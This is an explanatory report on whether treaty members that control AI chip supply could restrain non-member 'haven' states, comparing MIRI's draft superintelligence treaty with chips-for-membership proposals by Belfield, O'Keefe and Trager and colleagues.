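# Control of AI chip supply as leverage over states that stay outside an AI treaty

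## What an AI treaty haven would need, and how it differs from a financial haven

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to the most dangerous kinds of AI training. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until somebody knows how to build it safely. No treaty of this kind is in force. A common objection is that a state could stay out and host the work that members forbid. The MIRI team concedes that a single reckless project in a non-member state could undo the effect of all the members' restraint.

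A haven state is a state outside an AI treaty that hosts, or lets firms carry out, AI development the treaty forbids. The term comes from finance, but while a small island can become a tax haven by passing a law, it can't become an AI haven that way, because training a leading model takes a building full of machines that very few countries know how to make. The treaty members that together control the making of AI hardware and its key inputs would form a supplier coalition, which might be able to limit a haven's AI development without its consent. The coalition would act at chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain where so few makers control supply that they can cut off a buyer.

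Suppose a country of five million people has a large sovereign wealth fund, plenty of electricity and no chip industry, and has not signed the treaty. A firm whose home government has signed wants to train a model above the treaty's limit. The country offers the firm land, a power contract and a law that makes the training legal.

### What the project would need

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is the product of four numbers:

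training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of that peak achieved × seconds of training

The chips are accelerators, built for training and running AI models. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Say the firm wants 100,000 of them and runs them at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. They would do about 3 × 10^26 operations (FLOP), roughly thirty times the threshold of 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. These inputs are assumptions and will soon be out of date, because the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

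The firm would probably order something newer. The H100 had dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so analysts use it mainly as a unit. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, converts other chips by dividing their peak 8-bit rate by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but warns that it is crude, because memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software also affect how useful a chip is. Two clusters with the same count may therefore differ a good deal in how well they can train a model.

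A small rich state could pay for the haven's 100,000 H100-equivalents from its sovereign fund. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion, not including buildings. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips in January 2026 amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's power figures count only the chips, and a whole data centre draws about twice as much, so the haven would need about 130 megawatts.

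For comparison, Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. The example would add about 8% to that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if present growth continues, more than five times Singapore's total. A country's small size is no great obstacle to hosting a forbidden run today, but it could become one if forbidden runs keep growing.

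Chips are the most expensive thing an AI treaty haven would need, but not the only one. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. It sits in the same package as the accelerator, so whoever buys the accelerator gets the memory too. The chips exchange partial results throughout training, so switches and cables have to join them into one machine. The building needs transformers and cooling plant, and the machines need software and spare parts. The haven would also need skilled people to run all this, and a ban on chip exports would not stop them from moving there. The MIRI Technical Governance Team point out that few people can advance frontier AI, and that even a handful who moved to a non-member state would give its programme capability out of proportion to their number.

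### What a financial haven needs

A financial haven can produce most of what it needs at home. Its parliament passes laws that tax foreign profits lightly or shield company owners from inquiry. Its registry incorporates the companies, and local lawyers and agents keep them in good standing. None of this has to come from a foreign factory, though a financial haven still depends on outsiders in other ways.

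A financial haven depends on foreign banks, because money that cannot leave the haven is of little use to its owner. The haven's banks send and receive foreign currency through correspondent accounts, which they hold at larger banks abroad. The banks that provide these accounts for dollars are mostly subject to US law. In February 2018 the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau proposed barring ABLV, a Latvian bank with many foreign clients, from correspondent accounts in the United States. Within two weeks the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail.

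The United States has used the same dependence to pressure whole countries. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 set a 30% withholding tax on certain US payments to foreign banks that would not report their American clients. More than a hundred governments, including several well-known tax havens, made agreements to implement it. They did so because their banks needed access to American markets, although they had joined no treaty against tax havens. The United States obtained names and balances this way, but low tax rates and shell companies survived.

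Banking links are therefore also a chokepoint, and in one respect a stronger one than chips. A correspondent account is a continuing service, so the bank that provides it can cut the haven off at any time, with immediate effect. An ordinary accelerator of today, by contrast, runs without further permission from its maker once the haven has it.

| Input | Type of haven | Source | After the source cuts it off |
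|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators with their memory | AI | A few foreign makers | No more arrive; installed chips keep running |
| Network equipment | AI | Foreign makers | Expansion stops; the installed network keeps running |
| Power and cooling plant | AI | Mostly foreign makers | Expansion stops; existing plant keeps running |
| Spare parts | AI | Foreign makers | Failed machines stay down once spares run out |
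| Software | AI | Foreign firms and open-source projects | Copies keep working; vendor support and updates stop |
| Engineers | AI | Mostly foreign laboratories | Recruitment slows; people already there can stay |
| Laws and a company registry | Financial | The haven itself | Outsiders cannot cut it off directly |
| Accounts at foreign banks | Financial | Large foreign banks | Payments through them stop at once |

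An AI haven may also need to operate for much less time than a financial haven. A financial haven has to keep its service going for as long as it wants clients, which gives foreign banks years to apply pressure. The firm in the example needs its machines for ninety days. It then has a trained model, a file whose copies can survive the loss of every chip that produced it. Running the model for many users would also take chips, but a supplier that wants to prevent the training has to act before it finishes.

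The case for using chips as leverage is that they are physical, countable and made by few firms. At 72 chips to a rack, a common size for Nvidia's newer systems, 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks. Unlike bank transfers, chips travel in crates that customs officers can open. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a case in which Malaysian officials opened a crate of servers that the sender had falsely declared as electric components.

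Although chips can be counted, governments may not have counted them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told his parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the US government for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Serial-number labels can also be unreliable. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to move labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines.

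Even an accurate count of chips by location would not show who is using them, since people can use a chip from another country over a network. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* quotes the US official Jacob Helberg as telling reporters at a briefing, "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question." The haven in the example could rent chips abroad instead of importing them, but it would then depend on the foreign owner, who could end the service as abruptly as a bank closes an account.

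### Cutting deliveries and removing a stock

Governments control chip deliveries mainly through export licences, which are permissions to ship, re-export or transfer a controlled item. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that high-performance chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil would need one. Governments can bargain over licences as well as refuse them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that when the department authorised exports of advanced chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, it made them conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Much like the haven in the example, both countries are rich and have no leading chip industry of their own, but unlike the haven, they wanted an American partnership.

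A simple identity shows what refusing a licence can achieve:

chips next year = chips this year + deliveries − chips that fail or go out of use

A complete ban sets deliveries to zero but has no direct effect on the first term, the stockpile of hardware already inside the state when supply is cut off. The stockpile shrinks as chips fail, and shrinks faster if the haven cannot get spare parts, but the supplier cannot recall it. A coalition would need the owner's agreement or some form of force to remove it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft provides for seizing or disabling hardware as a last resort.

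Events in Malaysia after the November rule show the difference. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). The pause stopped deliveries but could do nothing about a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte had shipped legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and that later turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers, so the chips were countable. Its remedy was to ask the customer for an explanation and promise to halt future supplies if it confirmed a breach.

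Suppliers can still use future deliveries to bargain over chips they have already sold, and the November rule is an attempt to do so. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it covers data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents, and existing providers must obtain licences within ninety days or face restrictions on future exports. The threat should work on an operator that wants to grow, because a data-centre business quickly falls behind if it stops buying chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a cluster equal to 10% of one quarter's sales would equal only 1.6% of a quarter's sales two years later. The firm in the example would lose much less from a cutoff, since it already has its 100,000 chips and wants only one forbidden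 model.

The suppliers' leverage therefore depends heavily on whether the haven has its chips before they act. If it has none, refusing licences could stop the project outright, provided that smugglers and foreign data centres do not supply the computing power instead. If the chips are already running, refusing licences would mostly limit the next project.

### Where the world's AI compute has gone

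How many chips a haven could obtain depends partly on where they are now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate, published on 27 October 2026 and based on customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures.

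By subtraction, about 18% went to all other countries together. A haven does not need many chips, so American dominance of the total does not by itself keep a small buyer short. If the same share held for the world stock of January 2026, it would come to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 27 times the order in the example. That order is about 0.7% of the world stock.

The chips in a country may also belong to foreign companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is outside the United States. An American company may own a chip in Malaysia and rent it to a customer in a third country. If the host country became a haven, the owner could refuse to serve a project that the treaty forbids, and the host would have to decide whether to seize the chips.

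Several small and middle-sized states already host a lot of computing. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Like the Singapore figure, this one does not separate AI chips from other hardware.

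Estimates of rented computing are a closer measure of what a haven would offer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent clusters abroad that are suited to training advanced models and equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. About three quarters of the foreign data centres that serve China are in South-east Asia, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). If capacity is proportional to the number of sites, which is uncertain, the region hosts around 900,000 H100-equivalents for Chinese customers, nine times the cluster in the example. States with no leading chip industry can evidently accumulate enough hardware while suppliers are willing to sell.

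Malaysia and Singapore show much less about what happens once the suppliers object. Malaysia's government told operators of data centres with the most advanced chips to follow the new US rules, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government could help with American checks on companies there. Both governments want to keep receiving chips, and neither has tried to shelter work that a treaty forbids. The haven in the example has made that its business and may already have the machines it needs, so suppliers may be less able to restrain it.

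## The case that a coalition controlling chip supply can do without universal membership

The MIRI Technical Governance Team think that a coalition could restrain a haven anyway, provided the right states belong to it and start soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents their plan as a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its governing Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

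According to Scher and colleagues, a halt works only if it extends to all countries, but a country that never joins the treaty can still be halted if it can't get the chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The members therefore have to keep to the halt themselves and keep everyone else short of chips.

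Controlling chip supply is attractive because it does not depend on what governments outside the treaty believe. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful people want superintelligence so badly that no threat would deter them, and that a coalition has to make it impossible for them to build it. A government that dismisses the danger, or expects to get rich from superintelligence, still cannot train a large model without chips.

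### What the treaty would limit

The draft limits both the size of a training run and the number of chips that anyone may keep together without monitoring.

| Activity in a member state | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training a new model | Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports it beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
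| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | No monitoring needed |
| Keeping chips together | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility, under monitoring |

The Technical Body could grant exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and the Executive Council could veto them.

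The ban on new training starts at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. The haven's run of 3 × 10^26 would be about 300 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they expect better methods to get more out of the same number of operations. The limit for existing models is lower because developers have already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many large ones. Nobody can recall those files, but a treaty could stop people from improving them much.

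The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as speed, so a site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory also needs monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. An owner could not avoid monitoring by splitting them between two buildings joined by a fast cable. A single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, like the one that turned up in Shanghai, would be well over the limit.

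Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would exceed the limit by accident. That many chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The limit is set this high partly to make inspection practical. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, uses the same limit and notes that it is twice what the book describes as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues explain that smaller clusters are harder to find. Intelligence services can probably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but sites of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

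### How the limits would reach states that have not signed

A haven has not agreed to any of these limits, so the coalition would have to impose them by controlling the haven's sources of chips, starting with the chips that members already own.

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. It would also give the Technical Body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on site, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. A register like this would have shown Malaysia's trade minister who was importing chips. It would also make it harder for a member's company to sell old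 machines quietly to a haven. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, since a buyer might repair them.

The article's 120-day deadline does not fit the timetable in an appendix. There, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the rest. During those two years, small clusters could still be moved abroad. The haven in the example would have to buy at least a thousand clusters of under 100 chips to get its 100,000, and somebody would probably notice. A haven that needed only a few hundred chips could get them much more easily.

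Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the making of its processor and memory, through packaging and assembly, to the building where it is installed. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If a non-member wanted to buy AI chips or the equipment for making them, members would apply a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse the sale unless there is a good reason to make an exception. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips, down to the kind in an ordinary laptop.

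Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for chip-making equipment than for chips, even among members. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. Their reason is that a chip is useful for a few years and a factory for much longer. A state could join, build a chip industry with the members' help and then leave. A withdrawing member would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, though they admit that such terms are hard to enforce against a state determined to leave.

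The MIRI Technical Governance Team is confident in the sales ban because so few firms can make advanced AI chips. It argues that if China, the United States and their close allies were all members, no other country would have a realistic chance of making the most advanced chips. However, a haven outside the treaty might manage with less advanced ones.

A haven that can't buy chips might try to rent them. The draft does not forbid members to rent chips to outsiders, and relies on inspectors to make sure no customer uses them for a forbidden run. A company in the haven could therefore rent chips in a member state to run an existing chatbot, but if it tried to train a model above 10^24 operations, the inspectors would be expected to stop it. Members could go further and ban renting to outsiders, or ban outsiders from using members' AI models over the internet.

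The coalition would have to be able to tell whether a facility was running finished models, which is permitted, or training models, which is forbidden. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips, so a facility with slow cables could run models but not train them. They still want inspectors to have continuous physical access. Chips that could reliably report their own use, even when a state was trying to cheat, would take perhaps two to five more years to develop, plus time to produce them or refit old ones.

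Non-members would still have the chips they already own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects this stock to shrink because chips "break down with use and become obsolete with age", but it gives no rate. Chips become obsolete when competitors have better ones, and the same draft would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips. If members' chips stopped improving, a haven's old ones would stop falling behind. They would still fail eventually, but that matters little for a project that needs them for only ninety days.

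Scher and colleagues argue that members cannot ignore existing chips, even if new production soon outnumbers them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world total. The haven in the example could be dangerous with well under 1% of the world's stock.

### Sanctions and then force

Members would penalize a state that stayed outside and kept developing AI. The state would forgo the reward of access to members' chips, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes import bans on AI services from non-member countries and restrictions on the raw materials and other inputs that an AI industry needs. The import bans are meant to protect members' own companies. Without them, these companies would have to compete with foreign firms that spend nothing on safety or monitoring, and would lobby their governments to leave the treaty.

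Article XII deals with a state that continues anyway. It allows a member to take what the draft calls Protective Actions when there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to. These include sabotaging the work with cyberattacks, and seizing the chips or destroying them with military strikes. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be proportionate and must stop once the threat is gone. The member taking it must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

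The draft assumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the coalition would not have to prove what the haven's firm intended. A member could also strike without permission. The Executive Council would review the strike afterwards, but it could hardly condemn the United States or China, because they would be its only members and it would decide by consensus. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It had a council of fifteen that would decide most matters by majority. Members would also promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind the haven or its friends outside the treaty, and international lawyers disagree about how far self-defence covers attacks on a threat that has not yet arrived.

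Sanctions have a mixed record against determined states. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the sanctions that followed did not stop it from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Iran faced sanctions, sabotage of its centrifuges and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes. A small trading state would probably feel sanctions sooner than North Korea did, but ninety days is very little time for them to work. Members might have to choose between using force against the haven in the example and letting it finish the run.

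Members could use satellites to find a site of 100,000 chips in a non-member state, because it would have a large footprint and power supply and give off a great deal of heat. They could not demand to go inside, however. The draft's challenge inspections give a host 24 hours to let inspectors in, but that obligation binds only states that have signed the draft.

Members must refuse a haven chips, and must not help with its forbidden research or obstruct reasonable measures against it. But Article I does not oblige them to enforce the ban on non-signatories, as MIRI's *Summary* makes clear, and the draft only encourages them to help detect forbidden work there. Scher and colleagues think members will act anyway out of self-interest, because superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state. This is plausible for a government that shares their view of the danger, but a government with doubts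 could comply fully with the treaty and leave the sabotage to others.

### What the authors concede

The MIRI Technical Governance Team still want an AI treaty to have at least as many members as the NPT, which has 191 parties. Several important states declined to join the NPT at first, according to an essay excerpted by Bunk, a history website. They included France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, as well as India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina. This supports the idea that a treaty can start without some important states and grow. The MIRI team expect the founding members to pay for most of the early monitoring, which would make it cheaper for small countries to join later.

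The NPT is an awkward standard of success, though. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, North Korea built them after leaving, and the world has lived with the result. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence project cannot be allowed to succeed "even once", so a treaty with the NPT's membership and results would fail by their measure. Their case depends on chips being much easier to withhold than the means of making a nuclear bomb.

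The MIRI Technical Governance Team also consider it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. The two founders would bring in most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI places about 18% in other countries. The coalition would therefore need the Gulf states and South-east Asian countries that have been building large data centres, even though none of them makes advanced AI chips. The MIRI team expect such countries to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. The team propose sanctions on any that refuse.

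Delay makes all of this harder, because each year without a treaty puts more chips in more countries and training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, and note that the size of cluster that needs monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would be below a single chip after three years. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but the restriction would not bind a haven. The MIRI Technical Governance Team reply that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

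Delay could also change what the treaty has to control. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so they concentrated on controlling training. If somebody trained a model that could do a large part of AI research by itself, a haven with a copy could be dangerous without training anything. Members would then have to police the running of models too, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more invasive.

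A halt is also politically difficult. Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one. MIRI responds by listing rivals who joined forces against a common enemy, including the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists. These cases show that enemies can cooperate when they are frightened enough. But the longest coalition on the list lasted ten years, and a halt might have to last for decades. MIRI also admits that some people do not find the threat from AI clear.

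A haven could damage the coalition without ever finishing a model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that members may abandon the treaty and join the race if they are not certain they can stop an outside project. Control of chips would therefore have to be good enough to convince members that they could stop one, since they would be relying on it when they gave up their own advanced AI.

### The premises

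A haven needs only one open route to enough chips. The coalition has to close all of them, or else be ready to stop whatever gets through. The argument therefore depends on most of these premises being true at the same time:

1. The states that make AI chips and their key inputs all take part, and keep refusing sales when this costs their companies money. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, might not be able to sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT.
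2. States that already have large stocks of chips join as well, including those that make none.
3. No outsider manages to build its own supply of good enough chips for as long as the halt lasts.
4. Smugglers can't deliver enough chips for a dangerous run.
5. The chips already in non-member states are too few or too old for such a run, or fail before anyone can complete it.
6. Inspectors can recognise forbidden training on chips that outsiders rent from members.
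7. Dangerous training goes on needing a large number of chips, even if researchers outside the treaty keep improving their methods.
8. The models that exist when the treaty begins are not dangerous enough for a haven to do serious harm by running them.
9. Members find a forbidden project before it finishes, and at least one of them is able and willing to stop it, by force if sanctions are too slow.

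## The case for trading chip access for treaty membership

The MIRI plan relies mainly on refusing chips to states that stay outside. Other researchers would sell chips to an undecided state on condition that it follows the treaty's rules. They think a supplier coalition makes the best use of its control over chips by offering them to states in return for joining.

The government of the haven in the example might accept such an offer. The firm wants one training run, but the government probably wants investment, jobs and some AI capacity of its own. A lawful data centre with a steady supply of new chips could bring more of these than a single client whose project might provoke sanctions. The coalition would also gain, because its inspectors could enter a data centre in a member state.

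The MIRI plan also includes some rewards for joining. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure, and notes to the earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It call lawful possession of chips "a positive incentive to join the treaty". But under the MIRI limits, members could do little with a large cluster except run existing models. The researchers who rely most on rewards would let members keep building advanced models under supervision, which makes a large supply of chips worth more to those members.

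### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the proposal closest to a treaty built on this trade. Belfield proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would write safety and security standards, known as safeguards, for training the largest models, and would check whether states enforce them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the parties would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards. If the state later complied, they could start selling to it.

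Belfield takes the idea from nuclear trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants. A decade later, Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that did not accept the agency's safeguards. A state that wanted nuclear power therefore had a reason to let inspectors in.

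The safeguards would mostly apply to training runs above about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans new training. A developer would notify its government before such a run, and regulators might later demand a risk assessment or refuse permission. The example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would face this scrutiny but might pass. A country that wanted the business could perhaps join and still have it legally, which makes joining much more attractive than under a halt.

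The restriction would affect few other buyers. Belfield and his co-authors estimate in an earlier paper that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of all chips made with the most advanced processes, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield would also restrict the most advanced chip-making equipment, but not small-scale computing.

Belfield expects the supplier states to cooperate because they would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their own regulation and companies. He also thinks buyers would struggle to stockpile chips, since a developer needs each new generation to stay competitive. That is true of a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but not of the firm in the example, which needs its chips for only ninety days.

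Belfield would introduce the agreement in four steps. Suppliers would start with a registry of chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, they would record who is responsible for each chip at every stage and carry out random audits. Manufacturers would later build security features into the chips. Members would use chip sales to enforce the agency's safeguards only in the last step. Belfield says that building these institutions may take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. A haven could do a great deal of AI development in that time.

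Belfield admits that the agreement would give excluded states a reason to smuggle chips, build their own or find training methods that need fewer. States might also resent the agreement, as many resent the NPT, for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous technology. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to object if it limits their imports. China might see it as hostile, though he points out that it would give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the export controls of the time did not.

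### Chips for Peace and jurisdictional certification

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is one of two earlier proposals that offer states more than chips. Its title comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, since by O'Keefe's account they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the commitments.

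O'Keefe would let each recipient choose its benefits. One country might want cheap access to finished models and help adapting them to local needs. Another might want cash, or computing capacity reserved for running models. A small rich state would care little about cash but might value guaranteed computing capacity. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help design the scheme from the beginning, partly because many poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes delivered less than they promised, and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

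In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an International AI Organization certify jurisdictions, meaning whole countries and their regulators, instead of individual companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the international standards in law and show that it can enforce them. A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

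Certified states would refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states, and refuse to import AI-reliant products from them. The import ban means the coalition could still withhold access to its markets after the chips had arrived. If the firm in the example finished its model, it could not lawfully sell the model's services in any certified country. This would matter to a firm that wanted to make money, but much less to one that wanted superintelligence for its own sake. Trager and colleagues also limit their scheme to civilian AI, so it would not cover a project that the haven's army ran.

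Aviation regulators already do something similar. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country does not meet international safety standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a study finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This evidence is encouraging for ordinary commerce, where states want to keep trading for decades, but a haven that expects to gain enough from a single model may care less about its future trade.

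States often leave others to punish an offender because punishing it means losing trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making certification conditional on enforcing the trade bans, so a state that kept selling chips to an uncertified haven would risk losing its own certificate. They warn that this rule could also make the scheme fragile, because if a very large market left, others might follow it rather than give up trade with it.

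| | Belfield | O'Keefe | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | An international AI agency | International inspectors and fellow members, with powerful members also using their own intelligence | An international organisation that certifies countries |
| What members withhold | Large quantities of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models | Chips and other AI inputs, and access to members' markets |
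| What members offer | Chips, with some sharing of AI's benefits through the agency | Chips, plus benefits that each recipient helps to choose | Trade in AI products and inputs, plus help with monitoring |
| Whether a compliant non-member gets chips | Probably, but the paper is inconsistent | Only on terms that members set together | Yes if certified, though exporters could still refuse for other reasons |

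The proposals are least clear about a state that follows the rules without joining. Belfield's paper mostly makes compliance the test, but its summary of the last step would withhold chips from states "not participating" in the agency. The If Anyone Builds It draft is stricter and lets only parties to the treaty own chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. Selling to compliant non-members would help a government that wants the chips but cannot get the treaty through its parliament. However, a state that never signed would not breach the treaty if it stopped complying, so suppliers would have to write the treaty's duties into each export licence.

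### Bargaining with undecided states

The United States briefly had a rule that used access to chips as leverage, though its purpose was American influence and security and it wasn't tied to a treaty. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could import advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. Each country in a large middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, and could double that by signing an agreement with the United States. The Trump administration then dropped the rule.

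The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) advised the new administration to keep country groups and use chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states", which have not firmly sided with one great power. It proposed telling countries in the middle group that a good enough offer could move them into the favoured one. A supplier coalition could make treaty membership part of that offer.

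The coalition would have to set its limits carefully, because an allowance that suits ordinary business can still be enough for a dangerous run if nobody checks how the buyer uses the chips. The doubled allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents is exactly what the haven in the example needs. The rule also let each company in a middle-group country import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The Carnegie paper warned that a buyer could get around this limit by setting up shell companies. With 59 of them, it could have imported 100,000 in a year. At the paper's recommended limit of 300, it would need 334.

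The Carnegie Endowment article also suggested leaving the requirements for favoured status vague, so that American negotiators could ask for more. That may help in bargaining, but it suits a treaty poorly. A government is more likely to pass unpopular laws if it knows in advance that doing so will get it chips, and certification depends on published standards that apply to everyone.

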